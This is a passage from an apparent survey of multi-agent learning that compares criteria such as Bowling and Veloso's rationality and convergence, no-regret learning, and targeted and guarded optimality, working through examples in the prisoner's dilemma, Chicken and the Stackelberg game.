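| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 2 defects for ten rounds and then cooperates forever if player 1's first ten moves match a secret password. Otherwise, it defects forever. There are 1,024 possible passwords and player 1 gets only one try. For any learning algorithm, there is some password that it enters with probability at most 1 in 1,024, so no algorithm can respond optimally to all these opponents.

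Bowling and Veloso's definition avoids this problem, however. It covers only opponents who settle on a stationary policy, and it compares the learner only with the best response to that policy. From round 11 on, player 2 always cooperates or always defects, and the best response to either is to defect. A learner that defects therefore counts as rational whether it guessed the password and earns 4 a round or missed it and earns 1. The theorems about Q-learning and AWESOME confirm that algorithms can meet this requirement, but they can do so only because the definition doesn't account for how the learner's own early moves influenced the policy the opponent settled on.

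The objection is stronger if the criterion requires an exact best response after a finite time. In matching pennies, an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.5001 has only one best response. It would take about 100 million rounds for the bias to reach twice the typical random error in the observed frequency. A learner that guessed wrong in the meantime would lose an average of 0.02 cents a round compared with one that randomised evenly. A criterion with a deadline must therefore allow small errors, as the critics' own later criteria do.

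### Learning as teaching

Most of the remaining objections share the premise that an agent's designer wants it to earn a high reward. Powers and Shoham object that Bowling and Veloso's criteria constrain how the agent plays, not what it receives. This is only partly fair to rationality, since a best response is by definition a policy with the highest payoff, and Zhang states the whole requirement in terms of payoffs. But that payoff is the highest available against the opponent's final policy, and a learner may be able to earn more by influencing what that policy will be.

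Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with what they call the Stackelberg game:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row: down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

For the row player, down is better than up whatever the column player does. But if the row player always chooses down, a column player who is learning will settle on left, and the row player earns 2 a round. If the row player always chooses up, the column player will learn to choose right, and the row player earns 3. By playing a dominated action, the row player teaches the column player to act in a way that benefits both. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one can't separate learning from teaching when several agents learn together. Young (2016) similarly observes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that learning changes the thing to be learned.

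Teaching lowers the row player's payoff at first. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play, responding to the row player's past frequencies, and the row player has so far chosen down 100 times. Right becomes the better reply once up accounts for more than a third of the row player's past moves, which takes 51 rounds of up. The row player earns 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds. After that it earns 3 instead of 2, so it makes up the loss in another 51 rounds.

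A teacher who randomises can earn still more. If the row player chooses up slightly more than a third of the time, right remains the column player's best response, and the row player averages almost $\frac13 \times 3 + \frac23 \times 4 = 3.67$. Teaching doesn't have to benefit the pupil, though, because the column player then averages only about 0.67, less than the 1 it would get if the row player always chose down.

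A rational row player can't stick to any of these lessons. If the column player settles on right, the row player must converge to the best response, which is down. The column player, if it is also rational, then returns to left. If two rational learners converge, they can only reach the game's one equilibrium, down and left, where the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. Conitzer and Sandholm's defence must account for cases like this, because the successful teacher fails one of the supposedly minimal requirements.

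They accept that it is "entirely sensible" to treat learning itself as strategic, and that steering it towards a good equilibrium may be better than quickly reaching a bad one. But they ask what role learning then has, as opposed to computing an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. They also note that an agent needs a very sophisticated model of its opponents to predict how they will react to its behaviour over time.

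Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, gives another reason for caution. Teaching works only if the other agents learn, while learning needs no such assumption. Against a column player who always chooses left, the would-be teacher earns 1 a round forever and a rational learner earns 2. Two teachers can also get in each other's way, and Stone's example is a pair of "bullies" in the game of Chicken:

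| | Player 2: dare | Player 2: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1: yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If each player keeps daring in order to teach the other to yield, both get nothing.

The value of teaching also depends on how often the same agents meet. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, consider a large population whose members meet at random and anonymously in each round. Each player has little influence on its future opponents, so in a large enough population it loses little by considering only the current round.

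The Stackelberg game shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are 1,000 row players and 1,000 column players, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Choosing up costs a row player 1 point immediately. Even if that single move converted its opponent to right for good, the row player would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting that opponent in any later round, when it could earn 4 instead of 2. Leaving aside any indirect effects on other players, the expected gain is at most

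$$\frac{2}{1000}\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = \frac{2 \times 9}{1000} = 0.018.$$

Teaching is clearly not worth it. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the limit rises to almost 2, so the calculation no longer rules teaching out. Fudenberg and Levine make the same exception for sufficiently patient players. The objection from teaching is therefore weak for large anonymous populations but serious when a few agents meet repeatedly, as they do in nearly all the theorems about the two criteria.

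### Taking turns

Powers and Shoham find the requirement to converge to a stationary policy particularly hard to justify, and Chicken is one of their counterexamples. Two players who take turns, one daring while the other yields, earn 4 and 1 alternately and so average 2.5 each. Stationary policies can't match this. If both copies of an algorithm use the same stationary policy and dare with probability $p$, each earns

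$$4p(1-p) + p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + p - 3p^2$$

on average, which is never more than about 2.08. If they use different policies, one player may do much better, but the other always ends up with less than 2.5. The game has two equilibria in which one player always dares and the other always yields, and a mixed one in which both dare two-thirds of the time and average only 1.33.

Gordon (2006), in *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, makes a similar point with two people who go out every weekend. Both would rather go together than separately, but one prefers football and the other opera. An evening together is worth 4 to the person whose favourite it is and 3 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. With $\gamma = 0.99$, alternating between the two events gives each of them a discounted total of about 350. In the mixed equilibrium they end up at the same event only 49 per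 cent of the time, and each gets about 171. That is also the most that either can guarantee regardless of what the other does (Gordon gives 166.67, apparently a slip). Two learners that converged to the mixed equilibrium would satisfy both of Bowling and Veloso's criteria, but Gordon denies that this should count as successful learning. Gordon would rather have learners converge to equilibria where no agent can be made better off without hurting another.

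Conitzer and Sandholm argue for equilibria of the stage game partly because these equilibria don't depend on how much the agents care about the future. If agents discount the future very heavily, only the current round matters, so every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of a stage-game equilibrium in each round. A learner meant to work under any discount factor must therefore be able to reach a stage-game equilibrium.

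Turn-taking meets this standard. In every round of alternating Chicken, one player dares and the other yields, and neither could do better in that round by changing only its own action. Turn-taking therefore remains an equilibrium for any discount factor, without any threat of punishment. It fails only the requirement that players keep the same policies in every round. The argument from discounting supports playing some equilibrium of the stage game at each step, but not playing the same one forever.

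### Cooperation with Tit-for-Tat

The argument against convergence in the prisoner's dilemma is that a player can earn more by giving up the stage game's only equilibrium. If the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, a player earns $3q$ by cooperating and $3q + 1$ by defecting. Defection is therefore the only best response to every stationary policy, so two rational learners who converge must end up defecting, for 1 point each. But a learner that considers only stationary opponents will also defect against Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Powers and colleagues point out that this learner earns 1 a round after the first, whereas cooperating would earn it 3. Two Tit-for-Tat players also earn 3 each a round.

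This objection has a technical answer, which is to let the state of the game record what the players did in the previous round. Tit-for-Tat then follows a stationary policy, since it cooperates in states where the learner cooperated last time and defects in the others. The learner faces an ordinary MDP, in which defecting now leads to a worse state. Tit-for-Tat's next move depends only on the learner's own last move, so the learner loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the state. Starting from a round in which Tit-for-Tat is about to cooperate, any deterministic policy that depends only on the learner's last move produces one of three sequences of rewards:

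| Learner's behaviour | Rewards | Discounted total | Total if $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | $3/(1-\gamma)$ | 30 |
| Always defects | 4, 1, 1, 1, … | $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 13 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | $4/(1-\gamma^2)$ | 21.1 |

Cooperation is at least as good as constant defection if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3 \ge 4 - 3\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \frac13.$$

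The comparison with alternation reduces to $3(1 + \gamma) \ge 4$, which gives the same threshold. The threshold is also the same for a learner who has just defected and must decide whether to return to cooperation. Cooperation is therefore a best response from every state if $\gamma$ is at least one third. A Q-learner that observes the last round and explores enough is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, so it will learn to cooperate if $\gamma$ is above one third.

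Part of the disagreement therefore concerns the choice of states. When Powers and Shoham restate the rationality criterion, they specify a best response "in the stage game". Bowling and Veloso had defined it for stochastic games, where the designer can include any observed history in the state. Turn-taking in Chicken can also be handled this way, because "dare if I yielded last time and the other player dared" is a stationary policy once the state includes the last round.

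Including past rounds in the state greatly increases the number of states to learn about. If the state covers the last $k$ rounds of a game with two players and two actions each, there are $4^k$ possible histories, which for ten rounds is more than a million. Even then, the state doesn't cover an opponent who responds to the whole history of the game, as a player using fictitious play does. AWESOME applies only to games with one state, so it can't use this method. The larger state also doesn't guarantee cooperation in self-play, because constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium. The reply therefore shows only that rationality is compatible with cooperation.

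### Training runs, and other reasons to converge

Conitzer and Sandholm accept that equilibria of the repeated game are a reasonable concept and can lead to better outcomes, but they think a learner must at least be able to converge to an equilibrium of the stage game. Besides the argument from discounting, they point out that cooperation of the Tit-for-Tat kind requires players to hold complicated beliefs about what the others would do in situations that may never arise. Beliefs about what the others will do next are simpler, and their origin is easier to explain.

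They also consider agents that play only for practice. A designer may have a soccer program play against itself many times to prepare it for real matches. The rewards in these practice games have no value of their own, so it makes little sense to ask how the program should discount them or whether it should sacrifice some now for cooperation later. The policy at the end of training is what matters, as in Bowling's soccer experiments.

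This is probably the best argument for the convergence criterion, because a designer who needs a finished policy can use an algorithm whose policy settles. It also supports the stricter version of the criterion, which requires the policies themselves to converge. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that if only the long-run frequencies of an agent's actions converge, the agent may never randomise, and someone has to stop the learning and make it play the average. The stopped agent can't adapt if its opponent changes. The averages may also be slightly off, since some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which can't be the exact frequencies in any finite number of rounds. This error shrinks as training continues, so it matters little in practice.

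However, the argument covers training but not agents whose rewards count while they learn. For those agents, being able to reach a stage-game equilibrium is also a weaker requirement than always reaching one in self-play. An algorithm that cooperates with its copies when $\gamma$ is high and settles on defection when $\gamma$ is low would satisfy most of what Conitzer and Sandholm say in favour of stage-game equilibria, but it would still violate their criterion in the one-state version of the game.

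### Five research agendas

Shoham and colleagues believe that much of the confusion in the field arises because researchers pursue different aims without saying so. They distinguish five agendas, for which the two criteria have very different value:

| Agenda | Question | Value of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | How can learning serve to compute equilibria and other properties of games? | Convergence is useful |
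| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn among other learners? | Indirect at most |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | The criteria can conflict with the aim |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should the parts of a shared system learn? | Too little, because poor equilibria qualify |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn in order to earn a high reward? | Rationality fits; convergence needs a separate reason |

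Convergence in self-play is useful for computing equilibria if the learners are also rational. But AWESOME, WoLF-IGA and ReDVaLeR can't be used for this because they need an equilibrium before they start. WoLF-PHC could be used in games where it converges. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, adds that direct algorithms are often more efficient than learning. He sees a role for learning mainly when the rules of the game are unknown or nobody has a direct algorithm for that class of games.

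Fudenberg and Levine say that economists care most about the descriptive agenda. They agree with Shoham and colleagues that it is pointless to study whether arbitrary learning rules converge, and they don't think convergence to equilibrium should be the main reason to be interested in a rule. They want some reason to believe that the rule resembles actual behaviour. They see a possible link between good advice and good description, because people's ways of learning have evolved over a long time and so may be fairly effective.

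The normative agenda treats the choice of a learning rule as a move in a larger game. The Stackelberg game shows that an algorithm can have both of Bowling and Veloso's properties and yet not be in equilibrium with itself. In self-play in this one-state game, such an algorithm must settle on down and left, so the row player earns 2 a round in the long run. If the row player's designer replaces the algorithm with a program that always chooses up, the column player's algorithm, being rational, converges to right. The row player then earns 3 a round, so its designer has a reason to switch. Fudenberg and Levine find this agenda of little use because economists want to know whether and when play comes to resemble an equilibrium, and assuming that the learning rules are already in equilibrium begs that question.

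In the cooperative agenda, a designer controls all the agents and wants the team to do well. Suppose two robots each choose between two meeting points, and both get 10 if they meet at the first, 1 if they meet at the second and 0 otherwise. If they learn to meet at the second, they have converged to best responses, but the team gets a tenth of what it could. Shoham and colleagues see little role for equilibrium here, since the agents can't depart from the algorithm the designer gives them.

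Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, disagree. They argue that the two prescriptive agendas ultimately merge, because the agents in a typical system cooperate with some of their peers and compete with others. They borrow an example in which neighbours drive one another's children to school, each purely to save time, and say that an equilibrium analysis can predict how such a system will adapt. They also defend Nash equilibrium more generally with the replicator dynamics: if a population's mix of strategies returns to a resting point after every small disturbance, that point is a Nash equilibrium. This result helps to explain where adaptive agents end up, but it does not show that a designer should want that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Tuyls and Parsons show that the dynamics lead to mutual defection.

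Mannor and Shamma (2007), in *Multi-agent learning for engineers*, likewise stress that engineering applications generally rest on different assumptions from economic game theory models.

Shoham and colleagues place Bowling and Veloso's work in the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda, as an attempt to say what a high enough reward is. They state that convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself in this agenda. Rationality fits the agenda better, and practice lends it some support. In their 2003 survey, they describe the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between trading programs that computed no equilibria and mostly treated future prices as external events to predict, not as something their own actions influenced. By 2006 they knew of one exception, a program that had made good use of approximate equilibria. Treating prices as external is close to what a Q-learner does when it treats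 other agents as part of the environment.

Gordon proposes two more agendas. One of them, "modelling", is about which parts of a problem an agent can safely simplify and when it can ignore the other agents. This matters for the criteria because, as the Tit-for-Tat example shows, whether an opponent counts as stationary depends on the choice of states. Stone doubts that game theory is any help with some problems. In the simulated robot soccer he worked on, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. Stone saw little hope of identifying any sort of equilibrium in such a game with the methods of 2007, and without one nobody could check whether the players had converged to best responses.

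## Rival criteria of no regret, security and targeted optimality

Rationality and convergence concern a learner's policy, while most rival criteria set a minimum for its reward. Several of these apply even when the opponents' policies never converge. The oldest, which James Hannan and David Blackwell worked on in the 1950s, compares the learner's reward with that of the best single action in hindsight.

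### Regret and universal consistency

Let $r_t(a)$ be the payoff that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given what the others did, and let $x_t(a)$ be the probability with which the learner chose it. The learner's total regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl[ r_t(a) - \sum_b x_t(b)\, r_t(b) \Bigr].$$

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 60 of 100 rounds, and the player who wants to match has earned 5. Showing heads every time would have earned $60 - 40 = 20$, so the regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. In Bowling's definition, an algorithm has no regret if its average regret, $R_T/T$, is at most zero in the limit against every possible opponent.

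Powers and Shoham treat two requirements from Fudenberg and Levine as typical of game-theoretic work on regret. "Safety" means that the learner earns at least its security value. "Consistency" means that, against an opponent that draws its actions independently from a fixed distribution, the learner does at least as well as the best response to the observed frequencies of those actions. Universal consistency extends this guarantee to all opponents, which makes it equivalent to no regret.

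Rationality implies consistency, because a policy that converges to a best response also earns the best-response payoff on average. It does not imply safety. No regret does, since for any frequencies $q$ with which the opponent has played,

$$\max_a U(a, q) \;\ge\; \min_{q'} \max_a U(a, q') \;=\; \max_x \min_{a'} U(x, a').$$

The left side is what the best single action earns per round, and the right side is the security value.

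Fictitious play finds the best response to an opponent whose play has settled, provided that response is unique, but it can do badly against a copy of itself. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both begin by thinking B slightly more likely, so both play A. Each then sees the other play A, comes to think A more likely, and plays B. They keep switching at the same time and earn 0 in every round. A player who always chose A against the same moves would have averaged one half, which is also the security value.

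Any learner that never randomises has the same weakness. In matching pennies, an opponent who can predict its next action can make it lose every round, while the better of the two fixed actions would at least have broken even. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995), Fudenberg and Levine therefore study a randomised version of fictitious play. If $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's past frequencies, the player chooses it with probability

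$$x(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/\lambda}},$$

where a small positive $\lambda$ makes the player favour the best action strongly. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the opponent has shown heads 52 per cent of the time. The player then shows heads with probability 0.69, where ordinary fictitious play would do so every time. Its average payoff comes close to that of the best fixed action against any opponent.

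However, this player is not rational by Bowling and Veloso's definition. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock with probability 0.8, it settles on playing paper with probability 0.9991, so it never reaches the best response and earns 0.6994 a round instead of 0.7. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it shows that a learner can come very close to no regret without being rational.

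### GIGA-WoLF and the attempt to add convergence

A policy can have vanishing regret without converging. When two players using gradient ascent circle the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player's policy gives each action an average probability of one half over a full cycle. Any fixed action would therefore have earned zero against the opponent over that cycle, the same as the player actually earned. Each player has zero regret over every cycle, even though the policies keep circling.

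Martin Zinkevich's algorithm GIGA (Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent) extends gradient ascent to games of any size. It adds $\eta_t r_t$ to the current policy, where $\eta_t$ is the step size, and moves to the nearest valid policy. Zinkevich proved that GIGA has no regret. Like ordinary gradient ascent, it also learns a best response to a stationary opponent whose policy it can see, so an algorithm can both have no regret and be rational. But GIGA does not converge when it plays matching pennies against itself.

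Bowling combined GIGA with the WoLF principle. GIGA-WoLF keeps a second policy, $z_t$, which it never plays but uses to judge whether it is winning. Writing $P$ for the move to the nearest valid policy, each round has three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{x}_{t+1} &= P(x_t + \eta_t r_t),\\
z_{t+1} &= P(z_t + \eta_t r_t/3),\\
x_{t+1} &= \hat{x}_{t+1} + \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}\rVert}\right)(z_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}).
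\end{aligned}$$

The last step moves the played policy towards $z$ by at most the distance $z$ has just moved. Suppose a player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.8, its $z$ is at 0.6 and $\eta_t$ is 0.1. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7, the ordinary GIGA step raises the player's probability to 0.84, and the last step reduces it to 0.827. If the opponent instead shows heads with probability 0.3, the GIGA step lowers the player's probability to 0.76, and the last step lowers it further to 0.747. The player therefore moves 0.027 when it is doing better than $z$ and 0.053 when it is doing worse. Unlike in WoLF-IGA, the player does not need to know an equilibrium.

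With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, Bowling proved that

$$R_T \le 2\sqrt{T} + |A|\, r_{\max}^2\, (2\sqrt{T} - 1),$$

where $|A|$ is the learner's number of actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of any payoff. The proof bounds the played policy's regret relative to $z$, then adds the known bound on the regret of $z$, which follows plain GIGA. In matching pennies the total is $6\sqrt{T} - 2$, an average of at most 0.06 a round after 10,000 rounds and 0.006 after a million. The bound holds against every opponent and at every $T$, so it answers the complaint that the 2001 criteria guarantee nothing in finite time.

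The convergence result is much narrower. Bowling proved that GIGA-WoLF converges to a Nash equilibrium against a GIGA player in games with two players and two actions each. Powers and colleagues credit it with proven convergence in self-play, but Bowling did not prove this because the proof would have required too many separate cases. In experiments, GIGA-WoLF converged in self-play in almost every game. Shapley's game was an exception, but both players there had negative regret, meaning they earned more by cycling than they would have with any fixed action. Bowling therefore suggested a combined criterion, "negative non-convergence regret", which requires a learner to have no regret and either to converge or to achieve negative regret.

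Banerjee and Peng proved more about convergence for RVσ(t), which sets its learning rates by comparing its current policy with a known equilibrium policy. A factor $\sigma(t)$, which shrinks over time, controls how far the rates differ. The algorithm's regret is at most

$$2\bar{r} \int_0^T \sigma(t)\,dt + \log|A|,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the largest payoff. Average regret vanishes if $\sigma$ goes to zero, but convergence to a mixed equilibrium requires $\sigma$ to stay high while the policy is still far away. A suitable schedule can satisfy both demands in the games that their convergence proof covers, which include Shapley's game. Against opponents who eventually stop changing, they proved only that the policy stays among the near-best responses, without necessarily settling on one.

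*Using Adaptive Consultation of Experts to Improve Convergence Rates in Multiagent Learning*, by Hines and Larson (2008), uses a different kind of regret, the amount a player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Every player's regret is zero exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm, FRAME, tries new policies near the current ones and keeps those that reduce the largest regret. It converges to equilibrium in self-play and learns best responses to stationary agents, but its basic form requires every player's policy to be public.

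### Patterns, reactions and policy regret

A learner with no regret may miss simple patterns. If an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, each fixed action earns zero on average, so a learner that also earns zero has no regret. It could win every round by noticing the alternation.

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, address this by sorting rounds into categories, using only information available before the opponent's move. The learner must do almost as well as if it knew the frequencies of the opponent's moves within each category. If rounds are sorted by the opponent's previous move, the alternating opponent always shows tails in one category and heads in the other, so the learner must win almost every round. Learners can meet the general requirement if the number of categories in use grows more slowly than the number of rounds.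 They also proved that for any learning rule, some rule of their type does at most $\varepsilon$ worse, whatever the discount factor and the opponent. This guarantee covers early rounds as well as late ones, but only relative to the rule the designer started from.

None of these criteria accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to different behaviour. As Fudenberg and Levine point out, constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies their criterion for every choice of categories, even against Tit-for-Tat. Policy regret, a term that Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced in 2012, does count the reactions. Let $b_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$ be the opponent's move in round $t$ after the learner has played $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$. The policy regret of a sequence of actions is

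$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\bigl(a,\, b_t(a, \dots, a)\bigr) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\bigl(a_t,\, b_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing $a$ from the start, with the opponent responding to that. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat give these results:

| Learner | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
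|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 103 | 0 | 197 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 100 | 0 |

The two measures conflict for every learner in this game. Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whichever move the opponent makes, so ordinary regret equals the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated. A learner with no regret can therefore cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, and its average payoff against Tit-for-Tat falls to 1. The two measures agree when the opponent does not react to the learner, as with a stationary opponent.

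### Targeted optimality, compatibility and safety

Powers and Shoham let the designer choose which opponents the learner should play best against. Their criteria apply to repeated games with two players, known payoffs and average rewards. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ there must be a time $T_0$ such that, after any larger number of rounds, the learner's average payoff meets these conditions with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

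- Targeted optimality: if the opponent belongs to the target set, the average is at least $V_{BR} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{BR}$ is the value of the best response to that opponent.
- Compatibility: in self-play, the average is at least $V_{\text{selfPlay}} - \varepsilon$. Here $V_{\text{selfPlay}}$ is the lowest payoff the player gets in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good for both players and better for one.
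- Safety: against any opponent, the average is at least $V_{\text{security}} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{\text{security}} = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} EV(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $EV$ is the learner's expected payoff.

$T_0$ may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes in the game and the difference between its highest and lowest payoffs.

With stationary opponents as the target set, targeted optimality resembles rationality, but neither implies the other. A rational learner may take longer than any such $T_0$. A learner that meets targeted optimality may keep making occasional mistakes forever, because only its average payoff counts, and it only needs to meet the safety requirement against an opponent whose policy approaches a limit without ever becoming stationary.

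Compatibility rules out some poor equilibria that satisfy both of Bowling and Veloso's criteria. For example, the two robots that learned to meet at the worse of two meeting points would fail it. In other games compatibility requires little. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so mutual defection passes. In Chicken, no equilibrium dominates another, and the lowest equilibrium payoff is 1, equal to the security value, so compatibility guarantees no more than safety does.

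Powers and Shoham's algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets all three criteria for stationary opponents, with a $T_0$ proportional to $(b/\varepsilon)^3/\delta$, where $b$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Halving the permitted error thus makes the guaranteed waiting time eight times as long. The algorithm works in phases:

1. It begins as a teacher, playing a strategy called BullyMixed. This is the mixed policy that would earn the most if the opponent learned a best response to it. In the Stackelberg game, it is the policy of choosing up a third of the time.
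2. It continues for a further period, but if teaching earns less than expected, it may switch at random to a best response to the opponent's past play.
3. It then compares the opponent's early and recent frequencies. If they are close, it treats the opponent as stationary and chooses a best response. Otherwise, it keeps BullyMixed if that has worked, or uses a form of fictitious play based on recent rounds.
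4. For the rest of the game it follows this choice, but plays its maximin policy (the one that guarantees the security value) for a while whenever its average payoff falls too low.

When several replies are about equally good for MetaStrategy, it chooses the one that is best for the opponent. This rule helps two copies of MetaStrategy coordinate.

### The GAMUT tournament

The theorem guarantees only safety when MetaStrategy plays other learners, not how much more it will earn. Powers and Shoham measured those payoffs in their GAMUT tournament, which scored only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. MetaStrategy faced six adaptive learners, four fixed strategies and itself. It earned the highest average payoff of any contestant against every opponent except itself.

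BullyMixed earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy did against itself, because MetaStrategy always gives way to a successful bully, which then gets the better outcome in games like Chicken. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a form of Q-learning that takes account of the opponent's estimated policy. Hyper-Q sometimes found outcomes with high joint payoffs that MetaStrategy did not consider. The two bullying strategies finished near the bottom in self-play. In the few games where MetaStrategy was not the best, its generosity often seemed to be the reason.

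Excluding the first 180,000 rounds also left out the rewards lost during learning, which the polynomial time bound was meant to limit. In later experiments with four players, Powers and colleagues varied the length of the match but still scored only the last tenth. Their newer algorithm, PCM(S), averaged 0.259 in matches of 5,000 rounds and 0.272 in matches of 200,000, compared with 0.223 and 0.230 for GIGA-WoLF. PCM(S)'s advantage over GIGA-WoLF therefore did not depend on very long training.

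### Guarded optimality and the two grim opponents

A learner may have to explore before it can know the best response, and exploring can permanently reduce the payoff it can earn. Powers and colleagues illustrate this with two possible opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. Both start by cooperating, but one defects forever once the learner defects, and the other defects forever once the learner cooperates. Constant cooperation earns 3 a round against the first opponent, and constant defection earns 4 a round against the second. Whichever move the learner plays first, one of the two opponents would respond by defecting forever, and the learner could then earn at most 1 a round against it. No algorithm can therefore achieve the best payoff against both, or keep its policy regret low against both.

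Guarded optimality, their 2007 criterion, therefore compares the learner's payoff only with what it can still achieve after an initial period of exploration. This makes the criterion possible to meet, but a learner can also meet it despite avoidable losses. A learner that tries defection against the first grim opponent and earns 1 per round from then on counts as optimal, although a player who had always cooperated would earn 3.

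The criterion covers any number of players and divides them into the learners that use the algorithm, opponents in the target set, and the remaining players. A set of payoffs is enforceable if it gives each learner at least its security value and the learners together can secure it whatever the remaining players do, even if those players collude. After the initial period, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learners' payoffs must be efficient to within $\varepsilon$. That is, no enforceable set of payoffs is at least as good for every learner and better for at least one, even after subtracting $\varepsilon$ from each payoff in that set.

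With two players, this reduces to targeted optimality, safety and a stronger form of compatibility called auto-compatibility, which requires payoffs in self-play to be efficient among all the outcomes of the game. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma no longer meets the requirement. An algorithm that is rational and converges in self-play must settle on mutual defection in the one-state game, so it cannot be auto-compatible. A no-regret learner cannot be auto-compatible either, because efficient play requires at least one player to keep cooperating, and each round of cooperation adds to that player's regret.

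PCM(S) is guardedly optimal with stationary opponents as the target. Copies of the algorithm identify one another by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then a different one, a pattern that a stationary opponent is very unlikely to produce. They remove the stationary players from the game by averaging over those players' actions, then agree on a joint plan for the game that remains. A learner that finds no copies plays a best response if all the other players are stationary, and its maximin policy otherwise.

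In self-play with four players, PCM(S) averaged 0.559, compared with 0.340 for Q-learning and 0.255 for GIGA-WoLF. This advantage depends on a signal and a planning procedure that the copies share from the start. When a single PCM(S) player faced two copies of another algorithm, it did worse because it had no other player to coordinate with and often fell back on its maximin policy.

### Efficient learning equilibrium

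Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the efficient learning equilibrium in 2002, which requires the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium. A player who switches algorithms must gain almost nothing after a polynomial number of rounds. If nobody deviates, the players must also reach the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game within polynomial time. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such algorithms exist if players can see one another's actions and payoffs. The players explore the game together, then follow an equilibrium, and punish anyone who deviates by holding that player to its security value.

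Powers and colleagues use Chicken to show that this criterion conflicts with safety. Against a player who dares in every round, an opponent earns 1 by yielding and 0 by daring. The opponent's security value is 1, so if its algorithm is safe, it must yield in almost every round, and the daring player earns almost 4. For two safe algorithms to be in equilibrium, each would therefore have to earn almost 4, but their payoffs never add up to more than 5. A safe algorithm cannot prevent this by punishing the daring player, because the only way to reduce that player's payoff is to dare as well, which leaves the punisher with 0, below its security value.

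The argument also applies to rationality. "Always dare" is a stationary policy, and the only best response to it is to yield, so a rational learner also yields. No two rational algorithms can form an efficient learning equilibrium in Chicken if the players care about their long-run average payoffs.

### Opponents with bounded memory

Targeted optimality is more demanding when the target set includes opponents who react. Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* considers opponents whose choice in each round depends only on the last $k$ rounds. These include Tit-for-Tat and also the grim opponent, who never forgives but needs to remember only whether the previous round was mutual cooperation. To exclude unforgiving opponents, the designer can admit only opponents whose choices depend on the learner's past moves but not on their own, or only those who play every action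 with positive probability after every history. Alternatively, the criterion can allow for exploration, as guarded optimality does.

Their algorithm, Manipulator, replaces MetaStrategy's bullying with a bargaining strategy called Godfather. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its part. If the opponent does not cooperate, Godfather holds the opponent to its security value until the opponent does. Meanwhile, Manipulator records what the opponent does after each history of length $k$. The training time depends on $|A|^k/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the lowest probability the opponent gives to any action (or 1 if it responds only to the learner's moves), so it grows exponentially with the memory length $k$.

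On GAMUT games, Manipulator earned more in self-play than any other algorithm tested. It did less well in adversarial games such as matching pennies, where the players can't reach a mutually beneficial agreement. Plain Godfather did better in the prisoner's dilemma because it didn't explore, which would have made its signals to the opponent less clear, and because it gave the opponent more time to adapt.

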